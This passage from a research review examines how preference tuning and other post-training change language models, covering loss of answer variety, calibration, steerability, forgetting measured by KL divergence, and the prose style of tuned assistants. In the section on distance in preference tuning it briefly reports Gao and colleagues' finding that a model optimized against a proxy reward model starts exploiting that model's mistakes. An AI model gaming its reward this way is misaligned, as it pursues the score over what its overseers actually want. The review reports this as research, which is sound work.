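| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |

DPO removed more than a third of the variety that remained after SFT in the Instruct line, but only about a tenth in the Think line. Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's steep loss of variety during SFT to its data, about 2.3 million examples from just two teacher models. When a model already writes nearly the same answer every time, the chosen and rejected answers in a preference pair are both close to what it would write, so DPO has little variety left to remove. The Instruct model's SFT data came from more sources, and the model had more variety left when DPO began.

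This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate it because the two lines also used different preference pairs. Instruct's included multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by GPT models, and either difference could have made DPO narrow the Instruct model more.

The Instruct line started its SFT from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model. That Think model had kept only 38 per cent of the base model's variety, and Instruct's SFT raised this to 62 per cent. The 38 per cent loss in the table is therefore the net effect of both rounds of SFT. This shows that SFT can also increase variety, at least when an earlier round has severely reduced it.

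Results varied widely between tasks, which the averages do not show. In the Instruct line, DPO removed 63 per cent of the base model's variety on a test of predicting a program's output and 53 per cent on news summaries, but only 5 per cent on instruction following. On GSM8K, the school arithmetic problems, DPO increased variety by 21 per cent of the base level, and reinforcement learning then removed 37 per cent. A researcher who tested only one of these tasks could have concluded that DPO was or was not responsible for the loss of variety, depending on the task.

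The result also depends on the measure. For stories, the final Think model's variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, but a measure of distinct word sequences, adjusted for length, rose from 0.23 to 0.80. The stories became much more alike in meaning even as their wording became more varied, so a check for repeated phrases would have missed the loss of variety in meaning.

The RL-Zero models kept 93 per cent of the base model's variety on average, so reinforcement learning doesn't always narrow a model much. But they also improved less than the final Instruct and Think models, and variety is easier to preserve when training leaves most of a model's behaviour unchanged. The RL-Zero models' accuracy on GSM8K was between 50 and 61 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for the base model, 80 per cent for the Instruct model and 93 per cent for the Think model.

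### Turning off the reasoning

Written reasoning might make a model's final answers more alike by leading it to the same conclusion each time. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues gave the Think models an empty reasoning section, so that they had to answer without reasoning first. On GSM8K, the variety of the final model's answers barely changed (0.051 to 0.052), while its accuracy fell by 18 points. The researchers conclude that training built the loss of variety into the weights and that changing how the model answers can't undo it.

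The paper's results for summaries contradict this conclusion. Without reasoning, the final Think model's variety doubled on summaries of Reddit posts, from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35, and more than doubled on summaries of news articles. The summaries' quality also fell sharply, so the extra variety may have come largely from bad summaries. The conclusion holds for mathematics, but it is too strong as a claim about all 15 tasks.

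### Fewer errors or fewer ideas?

Variety can fall just because a model makes fewer mistakes. To separate this effect from a loss of variety among right answers, Karouzos and colleagues calculated D twice on tasks with checkable answers, once for all 16 answers and once for only the right ones. If variety also falls among the right answers, the model has lost some of its ways of answering correctly.

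The table compares the base model with the final Instruct model on two tasks. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit, and HumanEval tests whether it can write short computer programs.

| Task | All answers, base | All answers, Instruct | Right answers, base | Right answers, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 | 0.154 | 0.333 | 0.155 |
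| HumanEval | 0.411 | 0.093 | 0.123 | 0.091 |

On IFEval, variety fell nearly as much among correct answers as among all answers, so removing errors explains little of the loss. There are many good ways to write a short text that follows an instruction, and the tuned model used fewer of them. On HumanEval, most of the base model's variety came from programs that didn't work. Among working programs, variety fell only from 0.123 to 0.091, and a separate measurement found their structure about as varied after tuning as before.

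Karouzos and colleagues estimate the share of genuine narrowing at 83 per cent for IFEval, 57 to 64 per cent for mathematics and below 10 per cent for HumanEval. The averages in the table give about 91 per cent for IFEval and 10 per cent for HumanEval, so the exact shares depend on the calculation, but IFEval's is much higher in both cases.

The HumanEval result is based on little data. The base model rarely wrote a working program, and the paper gives its accuracy as 1.6 per cent in one place and 18 per cent in another. Correct answers can be compared only where a model produced at least two for the same problem. Few problems meet that condition for the base model, and they are probably the easy ones. The tuned model solved far more, so part of the difference between the two columns may come from comparing different problems.

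Stories, summaries and opinions have no answer key, so their variety can't be split in the same way. Some of the base model's variety on these tasks was surely rambling or off-topic text. Because that text can't be removed from the measurements, the overall losses of 62 and 66 per cent don't show how much useful variety was lost.

### Reliable answers and misplaced confidence

A model whose answers vary less is often more reliable. On GSM8K, the Olmo 3 base model solved 56 per cent of problems on its first attempt. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised this to 80 per cent, and at least one of the 16 was right on 95 per cent of problems. The final Think model solved 93 per cent on its first attempt, and taking the most common answer added only 0.4 points. The base model could already reach the right answer to nearly every problem within 16 attempts, and training made it do so on the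 first.

Tuned models also depend less on sampling settings. When Yang and Holtzman moved from a cautious setting to unrestricted sampling at temperature 1, the accuracy of the base Llama 3 70B on MMLU's science and mathematics questions fell from 78.0 to 63.5 per cent. The tuned version's accuracy fell only from 78.5 to 75.9 per cent. The two were almost equally accurate with the cautious setting, so for this task, much of tuning's benefit was fewer errors from random sampling.

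Reduced variety is a disadvantage when someone can use several attempts. On HumanEval, the final Think model solved more problems than the final Instruct model with one attempt (88 per cent against 81), but fewer with 16 (96 per cent against 98). Extra attempts help because a program's tests can pick out one that works, but an attempt that repeats an earlier one adds nothing.

Agreement between a model's answers can also mislead people about whether the answers are right. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) provides the classic evidence that tuning harms calibration. On a subset of MMLU, GPT-4's calibration error was 0.007 after pretraining and 0.074 after RLHF. Before tuning, an answer with a probability of 80 per cent was right about 80 per cent of the time. Afterwards, confidence and accuracy differed by an average of about 7 points. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*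 (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected the same fault in their RLHF models. Those models' probabilities had become too extreme but still helped indicate which answers were likely to be right.

The Olmo 3 results are more mixed. Agreement between samples serves here as a rough stand-in for confidence. On GSM8K, the most common answer was usually right. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, choosing the most common answer by vote lowered the accuracy of most models. Karouzos and colleagues argue that the loss of variety amplifies an error when a model's most common answer is wrong. This is true in principle, but their figures support it only weakly. Voting lowered accuracy by 1.4 points for the base model, 1.7 for the final Think model and only 0.1 for the final Instruct model, so agreement between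 samples was hardly more misleading for the tuned models than for the base model.

### Better stories that are more alike

Story writing shows the trade-off most clearly. GPT-4.1-mini compared stories from the Olmo 3 models with stories from their base model, and preferred those of the final Think and Instruct models 97 per cent of the time. Over the same training, the effective number of different stories among 16 attempts fell from 6.9 to 2.6. (This figure, the Vendi score, is 1 if all the stories are identical and 16 if they are unrelated.)

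A judge that reads two stories at a time can't detect that a model generates the same story for everyone else. The tuned model is better for someone who wants one bedtime story, but the loss of variety matters to a teacher who wants 30 different openings for a class, or to a magazine that receives thousands of submissions from the same model.

The preference stage accounts for only part of the rise in win rate and the fall in variety. In the Instruct line, the model already won 93 per cent of comparisons after SFT, and its variety had fallen from 0.54 to 0.28. DPO raised the win rate to 97 per cent and lowered variety to 0.23. The win rate may understate DPO's contribution, because a model that already wins 93 per cent of comparisons can gain at most seven points. Comparing the DPO model's stories directly with the SFT model's would give a fairer measure of how much the stories improved as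 variety fell further.

### Narrower views and lost steerability

On PRISM, a set of conversations about values and controversial subjects, both Olmo 3 lines lost 78 per cent of the base model's variety in meaning. Karouzos and colleagues also used a classifier to check whether answers contradicted one another. By this measure, the final Think model's answers still contradicted each other slightly more often than they agreed, while the Instruct model's agreed slightly more often. The researchers couldn't tell whether the contradictions reflected a real range of views or just inconsistency.

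In *One Fish, Two Fish, but Not the Whole Sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) had language models simulate many individuals and measured how much the individuals' concepts differed, for example in the colours they associated with words. No model produced as much variety as real people, and models with preference tuning generally produced less than versions with instruction tuning alone. Comparing against instruction-tuned versions gives better evidence about the effect of preference tuning than comparing against base models would.

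All of these studies measure what a model does by default or in simulated roles. A narrow default does little harm if the model can still take another view when a user asks for it. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether tuning damages that ability as well. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions in which each option reflects one side of a cultural difference, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained a model to favour one side, then tested it on new questions in three ways:

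- **Default:** which option does the model choose when the prompt favours neither side?
- **Steering:** does it choose the option for either side when told to?
- **Recognition:** can it identify which option belongs to which side?

The experiments covered six cultural differences, with a separate training run towards each side. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4; DPO on GPT-4.1 mini; and RLHF on Llama 3.1.

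Under SFT, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, which Dierking and colleagues call default collapse. With more training, they lost steerability, the ability to follow instructions to take the other side. DPO and RLHF had the same effects, and a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model worsened the loss of steerability. The effects extended to questions about work and family, which the researchers had kept out of training. When the models answered in their own words, steerability declined later, and some that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it.

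A model that ignores such an instruction may understand it but refuse to follow it, or may no longer recognize which option fits. The models usually failed at recognition on the same questions where steering failed, so refusal explains only a small share of the failures. The researchers then took Llama 3.1 models whose steerability had fallen almost to zero and trained them briefly on recognition questions alone. Recognition and steerability rose above 90 per cent on new questions, and the models mostly kept their trained default.

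Such a quick recovery suggests that tuning had suppressed the ability without erasing it. However, the recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so practice with that kind of prompt may explain part of the recovery. The training was also far more one-sided than ordinary preference tuning, since every question in the main runs favoured the same side. Dierking and colleagues don't present their setup as a description of deployed models. Their experiment shows that training a model strongly towards one view can make it hard for the model to express other views, even on request, but it leaves open how much this happens when the preferences come from many people who disagree.

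## Whether distance from the starting model predicts the losses

Dierking and colleagues' models lost more steerability when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weaker. Developers already measure the distance from the starting model during RLHF, as a KL divergence. If this distance predicted how much skill or variety a model was losing, they could track one number instead of running dozens of benchmarks. The best evidence for such a link comes from SFT and from reinforcement learning on checkable answers. There is less evidence from preference tuning, and it is less encouraging.

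### Estimating the distance

Developers estimate the KL divergence between the whole answers of the tuned model π and the starting model π_ref from samples, because nobody can sum over every possible text to calculate it exactly. They have the tuned model answer a set of prompts, calculate ln π(y|x) − ln π_ref(y|x) for each answer, and average the results. This estimates KL(π‖π_ref), the direction that RLHF penalizes.

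Small samples give noisy estimates. Suppose again that the reference model gives two answers equal probability and the tuned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The common answer contributes 0.59 nats and the rare one −1.61, and the true average is 0.37. If the rare answer turns up twice in five samples, the estimate is −0.29 nats, although a KL divergence can't be negative. A common remedy is to average this quantity instead:

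ρ − 1 − ln ρ, with ρ = π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x)

It has the same expected value, because ρ averages 1 over the tuned model's answers, but it is never negative. In the example, its two values are 0.14 and 2.39.

Another method uses the models' full probabilities at each position in a text:

KL_t = Σ_v π(v|x, y_<t) ln [π(v|x, y_<t)/π_ref(v|x, y_<t)]

where v runs over every token in the vocabulary. If the tuned model wrote the text, adding up KL_t over its tokens gives an estimate of the divergence per answer. If someone else wrote it, the sum measures how much the two models disagree along that particular text, which the tuned model might never write. To estimate the opposite direction, KL(π_ref‖π), the reference model has to write the answers.

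Whether divergence is reported per token or per answer makes a large difference. A divergence of 0.08 nats per token adds up to 16 nats over a 200-token answer. An answer sampled from the tuned model is then typically about nine million times (e¹⁶) as likely under that model as under the reference. For a 20-token answer, the same rate gives 1.6 nats and a factor of about five.

KL divergence from the starting model limits how much accuracy can change, but only on the prompts used to measure the divergence. If a model samples at temperature 1, the share of right answers can change by at most √(KL/2) (Pinsker's inequality), where KL is the divergence per answer in nats. The change can therefore be at most 5 percentage points at 0.005 nats, but at 2 nats or more the formula allows any change in accuracy. The limit doesn't apply at temperature 0, where a tiny change in probability can change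 which token is most likely.

### The claim in "RL's Razor"

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, make the strongest claim for KL as a predictor. They argue that how much a model forgets depends on its KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, regardless of the training method. Such a rule would be useful because nobody can list all of a language model's old skills, let alone test them.

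They first compared SFT with reinforcement learning by training Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, which Alibaba had already tuned as an assistant, on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools. Reinforcement learning gave a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no KL penalty. For SFT on mathematics and chemistry, stronger models wrote the example answers. The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and measured forgetting on six benchmarks, including MMLU, IFEval and HumanEval.

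Scores on the six benchmarks barely changed as the model improved at the new task with reinforcement learning, but they fell substantially with SFT. In mathematics, even a small gain from SFT came with a sharp fall. The researchers found the same pattern when they trained a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can and tested whether it could still open and close drawers.

To find out what predicted forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues ran a much smaller experiment. They trained a simple network to recognize pictures of clothing and to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. If the digit was even, the network could output any even digit and be correct. They then trained the network further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognizing clothes.

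Networks with perfect accuracy can be at very different distances from the starting network because many answers are correct, such as any even digit for a 4. Suppose the starting network, shown a 4, gives each of the five even digits a probability of 0.19 and each odd digit 0.01. A tuned network that always answers "0" and one that gives each even digit a probability of 0.2 are both always right, but the KL divergence from the tuned network to the original is 1.66 nats for the first and only 0.05 nats for the second.

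Shenfeld and colleagues trained about 500 models with each method, counting checkpoints. For each measure of change, they fitted a quadratic curve that predicts forgetting from that measure. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL from the starting network to the tuned one | 0.96 |
| KL from the tuned network to the starting one | 0.93 |
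| Total variation (half the summed absolute differences in probability) | 0.80 |
| Change in the network's weights, three measures | 0.34–0.58 |
| Change in its internal activations, two measures | 0.52–0.55 |

Some correlation between distance and forgetting is unsurprising, because a higher learning rate or longer training changes a network more in every respect. But KL predicted forgetting much better than the other measures did, and SFT and reinforcement learning fell on the same curve of forgetting against KL. Two SFT runs with different labelling rules had different trade-offs between learning and forgetting, but the same relation between forgetting and KL.

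In the most persuasive test, the researchers deliberately changed the distance. They calculated the set of correct labels closest to the starting network's own probabilities, and a network trained on those labels with SFT forgot less than the one trained with reinforcement learning. In another run, SFT on the outputs of a network already trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off. In this experiment, what the network learned to output mattered more than the training algorithm.

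For the language models, R² fell to 0.71, which is still a strong relation but leaves 29 per cent of the variation unexplained. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the rest to noise in estimating KL and accuracy, and mention that the errors around the curve average zero. That doesn't support their explanation, because the errors of any ordinary least-squares fit with a constant term average zero. Some of the unexplained variation may come from real differences between runs with the same KL.

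They also acknowledge that they cannot explain how a larger shift on the new task damages old skills, and that the relation may not hold for the largest models or for more varied text.

### Why training on a model's own answers stays close

Training is on-policy if the current version of the model generates the examples, as in reinforcement learning but not in ordinary SFT.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, in the simplest case, keeping only a model's correct answers to a prompt produces a distribution closer to the original model, in KL(new‖original), than any other distribution that is always right. The divergence is −ln p, where p is the model's original chance of answering correctly. A model that was right half of the time can therefore become always right with a divergence of only 0.69 nats. They also show that, under certain conditions, repeated training steps of this kind lead to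 the closest always-right model that the network can represent. Real neural networks don't meet one of those conditions, so the theorem explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee the outcome of a particular run. The theorem also uses the opposite direction of KL from the one that best predicted forgetting, although both directions predicted it almost equally well in the small network.

Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in another way, because it also pushes down wrong answers. To separate the two differences, Shenfeld and colleagues trained on the chemistry questions with four methods:

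| | Learns only from right answers | Also learns from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| **The model's current answers** | Reinforcement learning without negative rewards | GRPO |
| **Fixed answers from elsewhere** | SFT | SimPO |

The two methods in the top row kept old skills better and had a smaller KL divergence from the starting model at the same accuracy on the new task. SimPO, a preference-tuning method, behaved like SFT. This is the result in *RL's Razor* most relevant to preference tuning, because it suggests that comparing good and bad answers doesn't protect a model's old skills if other models wrote the answers.

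Some offline preference methods may do less damage than SFT. Thede and colleagues found much smaller losses from DPO than from SFT, perhaps partly because DPO, unlike SimPO, uses a reference model to keep the trained model close to the starting one. The pairs in the chemistry experiment also differ from ordinary human preferences, because they contrasted right answers with wrong ones.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion about on-policy training from experiments on four Llama and Qwen assistants of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each on instruction following, exam questions or an arithmetic game called Countdown, then measured the average fall in accuracy on the other tasks, which included mathematics and two safety tests. For Llama 3.1 8B trained on Countdown, SFT on a larger model's answers raised Countdown accuracy by 25.5 points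 but lowered average accuracy on the other tasks by 36.4 points. Reinforcement learning raised Countdown accuracy by 60.4 points with no average loss on the other tasks.

Their explanation also addresses Lambert's puzzle about why SFT forgets more, even though its objective favours broad coverage. They simulated a model's probabilities as a curve over a line, with old knowledge in one place and the new task in another. When the curve had one hump, it had to move away from the old knowledge to reach the new task, and the objective corresponding to SFT kept slightly more overlap with the old knowledge. When the curve had two humps, the objective corresponding to reinforcement learning moved the spare hump to the new task and left the other almost unchanged, while the SFT objective took probability from the old hump to cover the new task. This could resolve the puzzle, but the spare hump is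 an assumption, and nobody has shown that language models' probabilities are so clearly separated.

### Results that don't fit the rule

Chen and colleagues tested whether SFT could be made safe by training only on the starting model's own correct answers, as the theorem about keeping right answers suggests. The resulting models still forgot much more than models trained with reinforcement learning that made similar gains on the new task. Lowering the learning rate reduced both the forgetting and the gain.

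No fully correct target could be closer to the starting model than the one used in this training, so the problem probably lay in how training moved the model toward it. Two passes over a fixed sample at a high learning rate can make a model concentrate on the particular answers in the sample. Chen and colleagues greatly reduced forgetting, nearly to the level of reinforcement learning, by having the model write fresh answers at the start of each pass.

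They also tested the relation between KL and forgetting, and reported that it did not always hold. Reinforcement learning had similar trade-offs between gains and losses with a KL penalty of 0.05 and with no penalty, except in the Llama models trained to follow instructions. The penalty therefore wasn't the main reason that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting, though this result doesn't show whether the distance itself predicts forgetting.

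*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, February 2026) more explicitly challenges the idea that distance predicts the losses. The researchers trained released assistants on documents to teach them new facts. One collection, KUP, contained 5,000 invented news-style passages that contradicted facts the models had learned. The other, BioASQ, contained 3,226 biomedical documents. They used several training methods, measured each tuned model's average KL per token from the starting model on the training data, and compared it with the losses on IFEval and a set of hard mathematics problems.

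| Model | Training documents | Correlation with loss on IFEval | Correlation with loss in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | KUP | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | BioASQ | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | KUP | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | BioASQ | −0.55 | −0.40 |

A larger KL divergence from the starting model was associated with more forgetting on the news passages, but with less forgetting on the biomedical documents in three cases out of four.

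Each correlation uses only six models, as Padmanabhan and colleagues acknowledge. With six points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 in magnitude to differ significantly from zero, and none of the eight does. The approximate 95 per cent interval for −0.55 is wide, from −0.94 to +0.47, but it excludes the correlation of about 0.84 that an R² of 0.71 implies. This is some evidence that the relation in *RL's Razor* doesn't carry over unchanged.

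Biomedical training also caused less forgetting overall. Plain fine-tuning on BioASQ left Llama's IFEval score unchanged at 85.25. When most runs lose little, chance differences between them can easily hide a real relation between distance and loss. The measurement also differed because the models learned from documents rather than from answers to questions.

A KL penalty protected some of these models but not others. On the news passages, plain fine-tuning cut Qwen 2.5 3B's mathematics score from 37.2 to 23.9, while adding the penalty kept it at 36.2. The penalty did little for Qwen 2.5 7B, whose score fell from 49.9 to 24.5 without it and to 27.6 with it. Llama's IFEval score was slightly lower with the penalty (64.9) than without it (68.1).

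### Distance in preference tuning

None of these experiments used human preferences, and the reason reinforcement learning stays close to the starting model may not apply when a reward model gives the scores. With a right-or-wrong reward, a model can stop changing once it no longer gives wrong answers. A reward model gives almost every answer a different score, so without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best policy is to write only the highest-scoring answer. If the starting model would have written that answer once in a million attempts, the best policy is 13.8 nats away from it, however gradual the training is.

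On-policy training can still cause capability losses. InstructGPT's RLHF stage trained the model on its own answers, yet scores fell on tasks unlike the training prompts, and even a much stronger KL penalty did not fully prevent the drop.

The classic study of distance in preference tuning asks about something else, namely how much KL a model can accumulate before its answers get worse by the standard that the preferences were meant to capture. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, optimized language models against the smaller ones, and tracked the score from the large one. With d as the square root of KL(π‖π_ref), the true score under reinforcement learning followed the curve

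R(d) = d (a − b ln d)

The true score rises at first and then falls, as the language model begins to exploit the smaller reward model's mistakes. The values of a and b depend on that reward model. If a = 1 and b = 0.4, the true score peaks at a KL of about 20 nats and has fallen by nearly 40 per cent at 80 nats. If b = 0.3, it is still rising at 80 nats and peaks at about 106. Developers therefore can't assume that a KL limit that is safe for one reward model is safe for another.

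Gao and his co-authors also found that adding a KL penalty did not improve the true score that a model reached at a given KL. In their setup, the penalty worked much like stopping training early. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings. The curves measure answer quality on the kind of prompts used in training, so they don't show what happened to translation or arithmetic.

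Distance doesn't reliably predict variety either. Kirk and colleagues had found that RLHF makes a model's answers to the same prompt more alike, and then tested whether a stronger KL penalty would restore the variety. The stronger penalty made the answers worse, as expected when a model learns less from the reward, but it also made the answers to each prompt less varied. The optimum of RLHF gets closer to the more varied SFT model as the penalty grows, so it doesn't easily explain this result. But real training runs stop short of the optimum, and the penalty can affect how a model changes during training as well as which model is optimal.

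In DPO, the coefficient β serves as the penalty. Yuan cites Marco Pollanen's *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026), which varied β while tuning a Llama model. The preference margin had a correlation of −0.91 with performance on logic tasks, so models that separated chosen from rejected answers most clearly tended to do worst on those tasks. A large margin therefore isn't necessarily a sign of a good model. However, the margin isn't a KL divergence, because it reflects only the texts in the preference pairs, and comparing separate runs doesn't show how reasoning changes as the margin grows within one run.

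### A small KL beside a large loss

Yuan's DPO experiment on company filings is the clearest case of a severe loss with a low KL. Yuan measured the KL per token between the tuned model and its SFT reference at the four later checkpoints, averaged over eight runs. He measured it only on the correct answers to the extraction task.

| Point in training | KL per token on extraction answers | Extraction accuracy | Tool-call accuracy | Routing accuracy |
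|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0 | 97.5% | 98.8% | 93.8% |
| Margin 1 | 0.022 | 99.5% | 93.9% | 81.6% |
| Margin 3 | 0.057 | 98.8% | 89.1% | 58.7% |
| Margin 5 | 0.083 | 97.9% | 93.0% | 62.6% |
| End | 0.082 | 97.0% | 95.2% | 63.6% |

The KL of 0.08 applies to extraction, where accuracy hardly changed, so the two results agree there. Routing fell by 30 points, but Yuan didn't measure KL on the routing prompts and notes that the drift there may be larger. We therefore can't conclude that a KL of 0.08 caused the routing loss or failed to predict it.

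KL on one task can be a poor guide to performance on another, even within the same runs. Between margins 3 and 5, KL on the extraction answers rose by almost half, while tool calls and routing each recovered about four points, so a developer who tracked only extraction KL would have expected the losses to grow.

The apparent distance between the two models also depended heavily on the text used to measure it. With the same full-precision weights, the rejected answers in the preference data became less likely by 5.9 nats per token, and the chosen answers by only 0.03. These figures aren't KL divergences, because they measure changes in the probability of fixed texts that another model wrote.

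Nor does a large loss need a dramatic KL, even on the prompts where it occurs. If a model samples its answers and its accuracy falls from 93.75 to 63.59 per cent, the divergence per answer must be at least

0.636 ln(0.636/0.938) + 0.364 ln(0.364/0.063) ≈ 0.4 nats

This minimum is the KL divergence between the two distributions over "right" and "wrong", and the divergence between the distributions over full answers can't be smaller. A routing label has three to six tokens, so the minimum is about 0.07 to 0.13 nats per token, close to the 0.08 on the extraction answers. Yuan's model always chose its most likely token, so even this minimum doesn't apply to it. Short answers can therefore go badly wrong even when the KL per token looks reassuringly low.

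### An alarm and a control

KL is most useful within a single training run, when the prompts, direction, unit and method of estimation stay the same. A sudden rise then means the model's behaviour is changing quickly, so a developer has reason to stop and run benchmarks. A developer can also limit the change with a KL penalty or by stopping early, but the penalty restrains wanted changes along with harmful ones.

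Measuring KL on several kinds of prompt is more informative than measuring it only on the training prompts. If Yuan had logged KL on routing requests during training, for example, Yuan might have had an early warning. Prompts for old tasks are much easier to collect than answer keys, and estimating KL requires only the prompts. But a high KL on mathematics prompts could mean that the model has lost skill, changed its style of explanation, or improved.

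A single KL value is not enough to tell which skill a model has lost. In Padmanabhan and colleagues' experiments, plain fine-tuning on the news passages lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's score by 25 points in mathematics but only 1.4 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, even though both scores came from the same model at the same distance from its start.

How much each skill had improved earlier predicted which skills would decline better than distance from the starting model did. Mathematics, programming and instruction following had improved most between the base models and the released assistants, and further training damaged them most. Across seven tasks, the correlation between the earlier gain and the later loss was between 0.83 and 0.98 for three models and 0.56 for a fourth. The assistant's score is used to calculate both the gain and the loss, so chance errors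 in it make these correlations look somewhat stronger than they are, but the gains and losses are too large for that to be the whole explanation. For example, Qwen 2.5 7B had gained 22 points in mathematics after pretraining and lost slightly more than that in a single pass through the news passages.

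## Style and behaviour in released models

Measuring how much a tuned model differs from the model it started as requires both, but the companies behind the most popular assistants release only the finished one. Outsiders can still detect changes that affect users, including unannounced ones, by sending an assistant thousands of prompts and studying its answers. They can seldom tell whether preference tuning caused a change, because an assistant has usually also gone through SFT and other training, and the company may have altered its hidden instructions. Comparing an open assistant with its base model rules out pretraining as the cause, but not SFT.

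### Grammar and vocabulary

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) compared human and machine prose on 66 features catalogued by the linguist Douglas Biber. The features include word length, hedges such as "almost", and nominalizations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives ("development", "robustness"). The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in February 2025.

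The researchers collected about 12,000 English texts, ranging from podcast transcripts and film scripts to academic articles, and took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each. Every model read the first passage and wrote 500 more words in the same style, which the researchers compared with the human author's second passage. Both continue the same text, so differences of genre and subject largely cancel out. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, and the base and assistant versions of Meta's Llama 3 at 8 and 70 billion parameters.

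The tuned models used present participial clauses two to five times as often as people did. GPT-4o put two into one sentence about a wrestler: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." The tuned models used nominalizations about 1.5 to 2 times as often as people did. The Llama base models were closer to human rates on both features. Size made little difference between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions.

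Vocabulary changed too. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did, and "tapestry" appeared in 23 per cent of its passages. A few of these counts reflect chat habits more than general word choice. The smaller Llama assistant used "continuation" 52 times as often as people did, partly because it sometimes began by announcing a continuation of the text.

The Llama comparison is good evidence that something after pretraining changed the models' grammar. Meta's assistants went through both SFT and preference tuning, and Reinhart and colleagues say they can't identify the cause more precisely. The test also suits base models, because their whole training consists of continuing text, while an assistant has to treat the passage as a request. The base models' prose still differed from human prose. A flexible classifier typically told a model's passages from human ones with 93 to 98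 per cent accuracy. A simpler classifier that only adds up the features did about as well on the tuned models but reached only about 75 per cent on the base models.

The same style appears even when users try to prevent it. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that models asked for only minimal edits to an essay still raised the number of adjectives by 40 to 87 per cent and cut pronouns by 31 to 56 per cent. Human editors typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5 per cent. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth and Gracheva, 2026) tested seven tuned open models on five kinds of text. All seven differed from human usage, and which one came closest depended on the kind of text, not model size.

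### A study that found no significant difference

Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, reached the opposite conclusion about tuning. The study counted 24 surface features, including headings, bullet points, semicolons and stock phrases such as "delve into", and calculated an amplification ratio for each:

amplification = frequency in the model's answers / frequency in a sample of training text

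Each model wrote 1,000 answers to 15 prompts, all asking for expository essays on subjects such as remote work. The table shows the average ratio over the features for four pairs of models. A ratio of 1 means the model uses the feature as often as the training text does.

| Model pair | Base model | Tuned model | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | 0.26 |
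| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | 0.46 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Mahapatra concludes that alignment training doesn't cause the familiar "AI voice". The table doesn't support so strong a claim, because the average rose in three of the four pairs and a test that can't detect a thirteenfold rise has very little power. Showing that tuning has no effect would require an equivalence test like the one Yuan used.

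The test is weak because one or two features dominate each average. OLMo's assistant had a ratio of 2,097 for headings, which alone contributes about 87 of its 104.6 average. That ratio depends almost entirely on the choice of training text. Mahapatra compared OLMo with a sample of Dolma, where headings make up 0.000042 per cent of tokens, and the other models with the Pile, where they make up 0.034 per cent. OLMo's assistant produced about one heading per 1,100 tokens, which would have given a ratio of about 2.6 against the Pile.

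Averaging ratios also hides features that a model avoids. If one feature is ten times too common and another ten times too rare, their ratios are 10 and 0.1, and the second contributes only 0.05 to the average of 5.05. Mahapatra found that most models used far fewer semicolons than the training text, but a further drop after tuning could barely lower the average.

The comparison text matters even more. A human-written analysis of remote work would also contain "in conclusion" more often than a typical page of the Pile, which includes everything from fiction to computer code. This difference in genre inflates the ratios of both base and tuned models, so it can hide the effect of tuning. Mahapatra calls it "context shift" and considers it the main source of the amplification. That may well be right, in which case measuring what tuning adds would require human essays on the same subjects. Reinhart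 and colleagues avoided the problem by pairing every machine passage with a human counterpart. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) also scales each model's shift by the variation between consecutive passages of human text.

The two studies also measure different habits, and a base model can share an assistant's stock phrases without sharing its grammar. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B already used "delve into" 178 times as often as it appears in the Pile, perhaps because the prompts called for essays or because recent pretraining data include text by earlier assistants. None of Mahapatra's pairs compares the same model before and after its preference stage. The Mistral pair combines a base model from one release with an assistant from an earlier one, and the paper describes only the two Llama assistants as trained with RLHF on top of instruction tuning.

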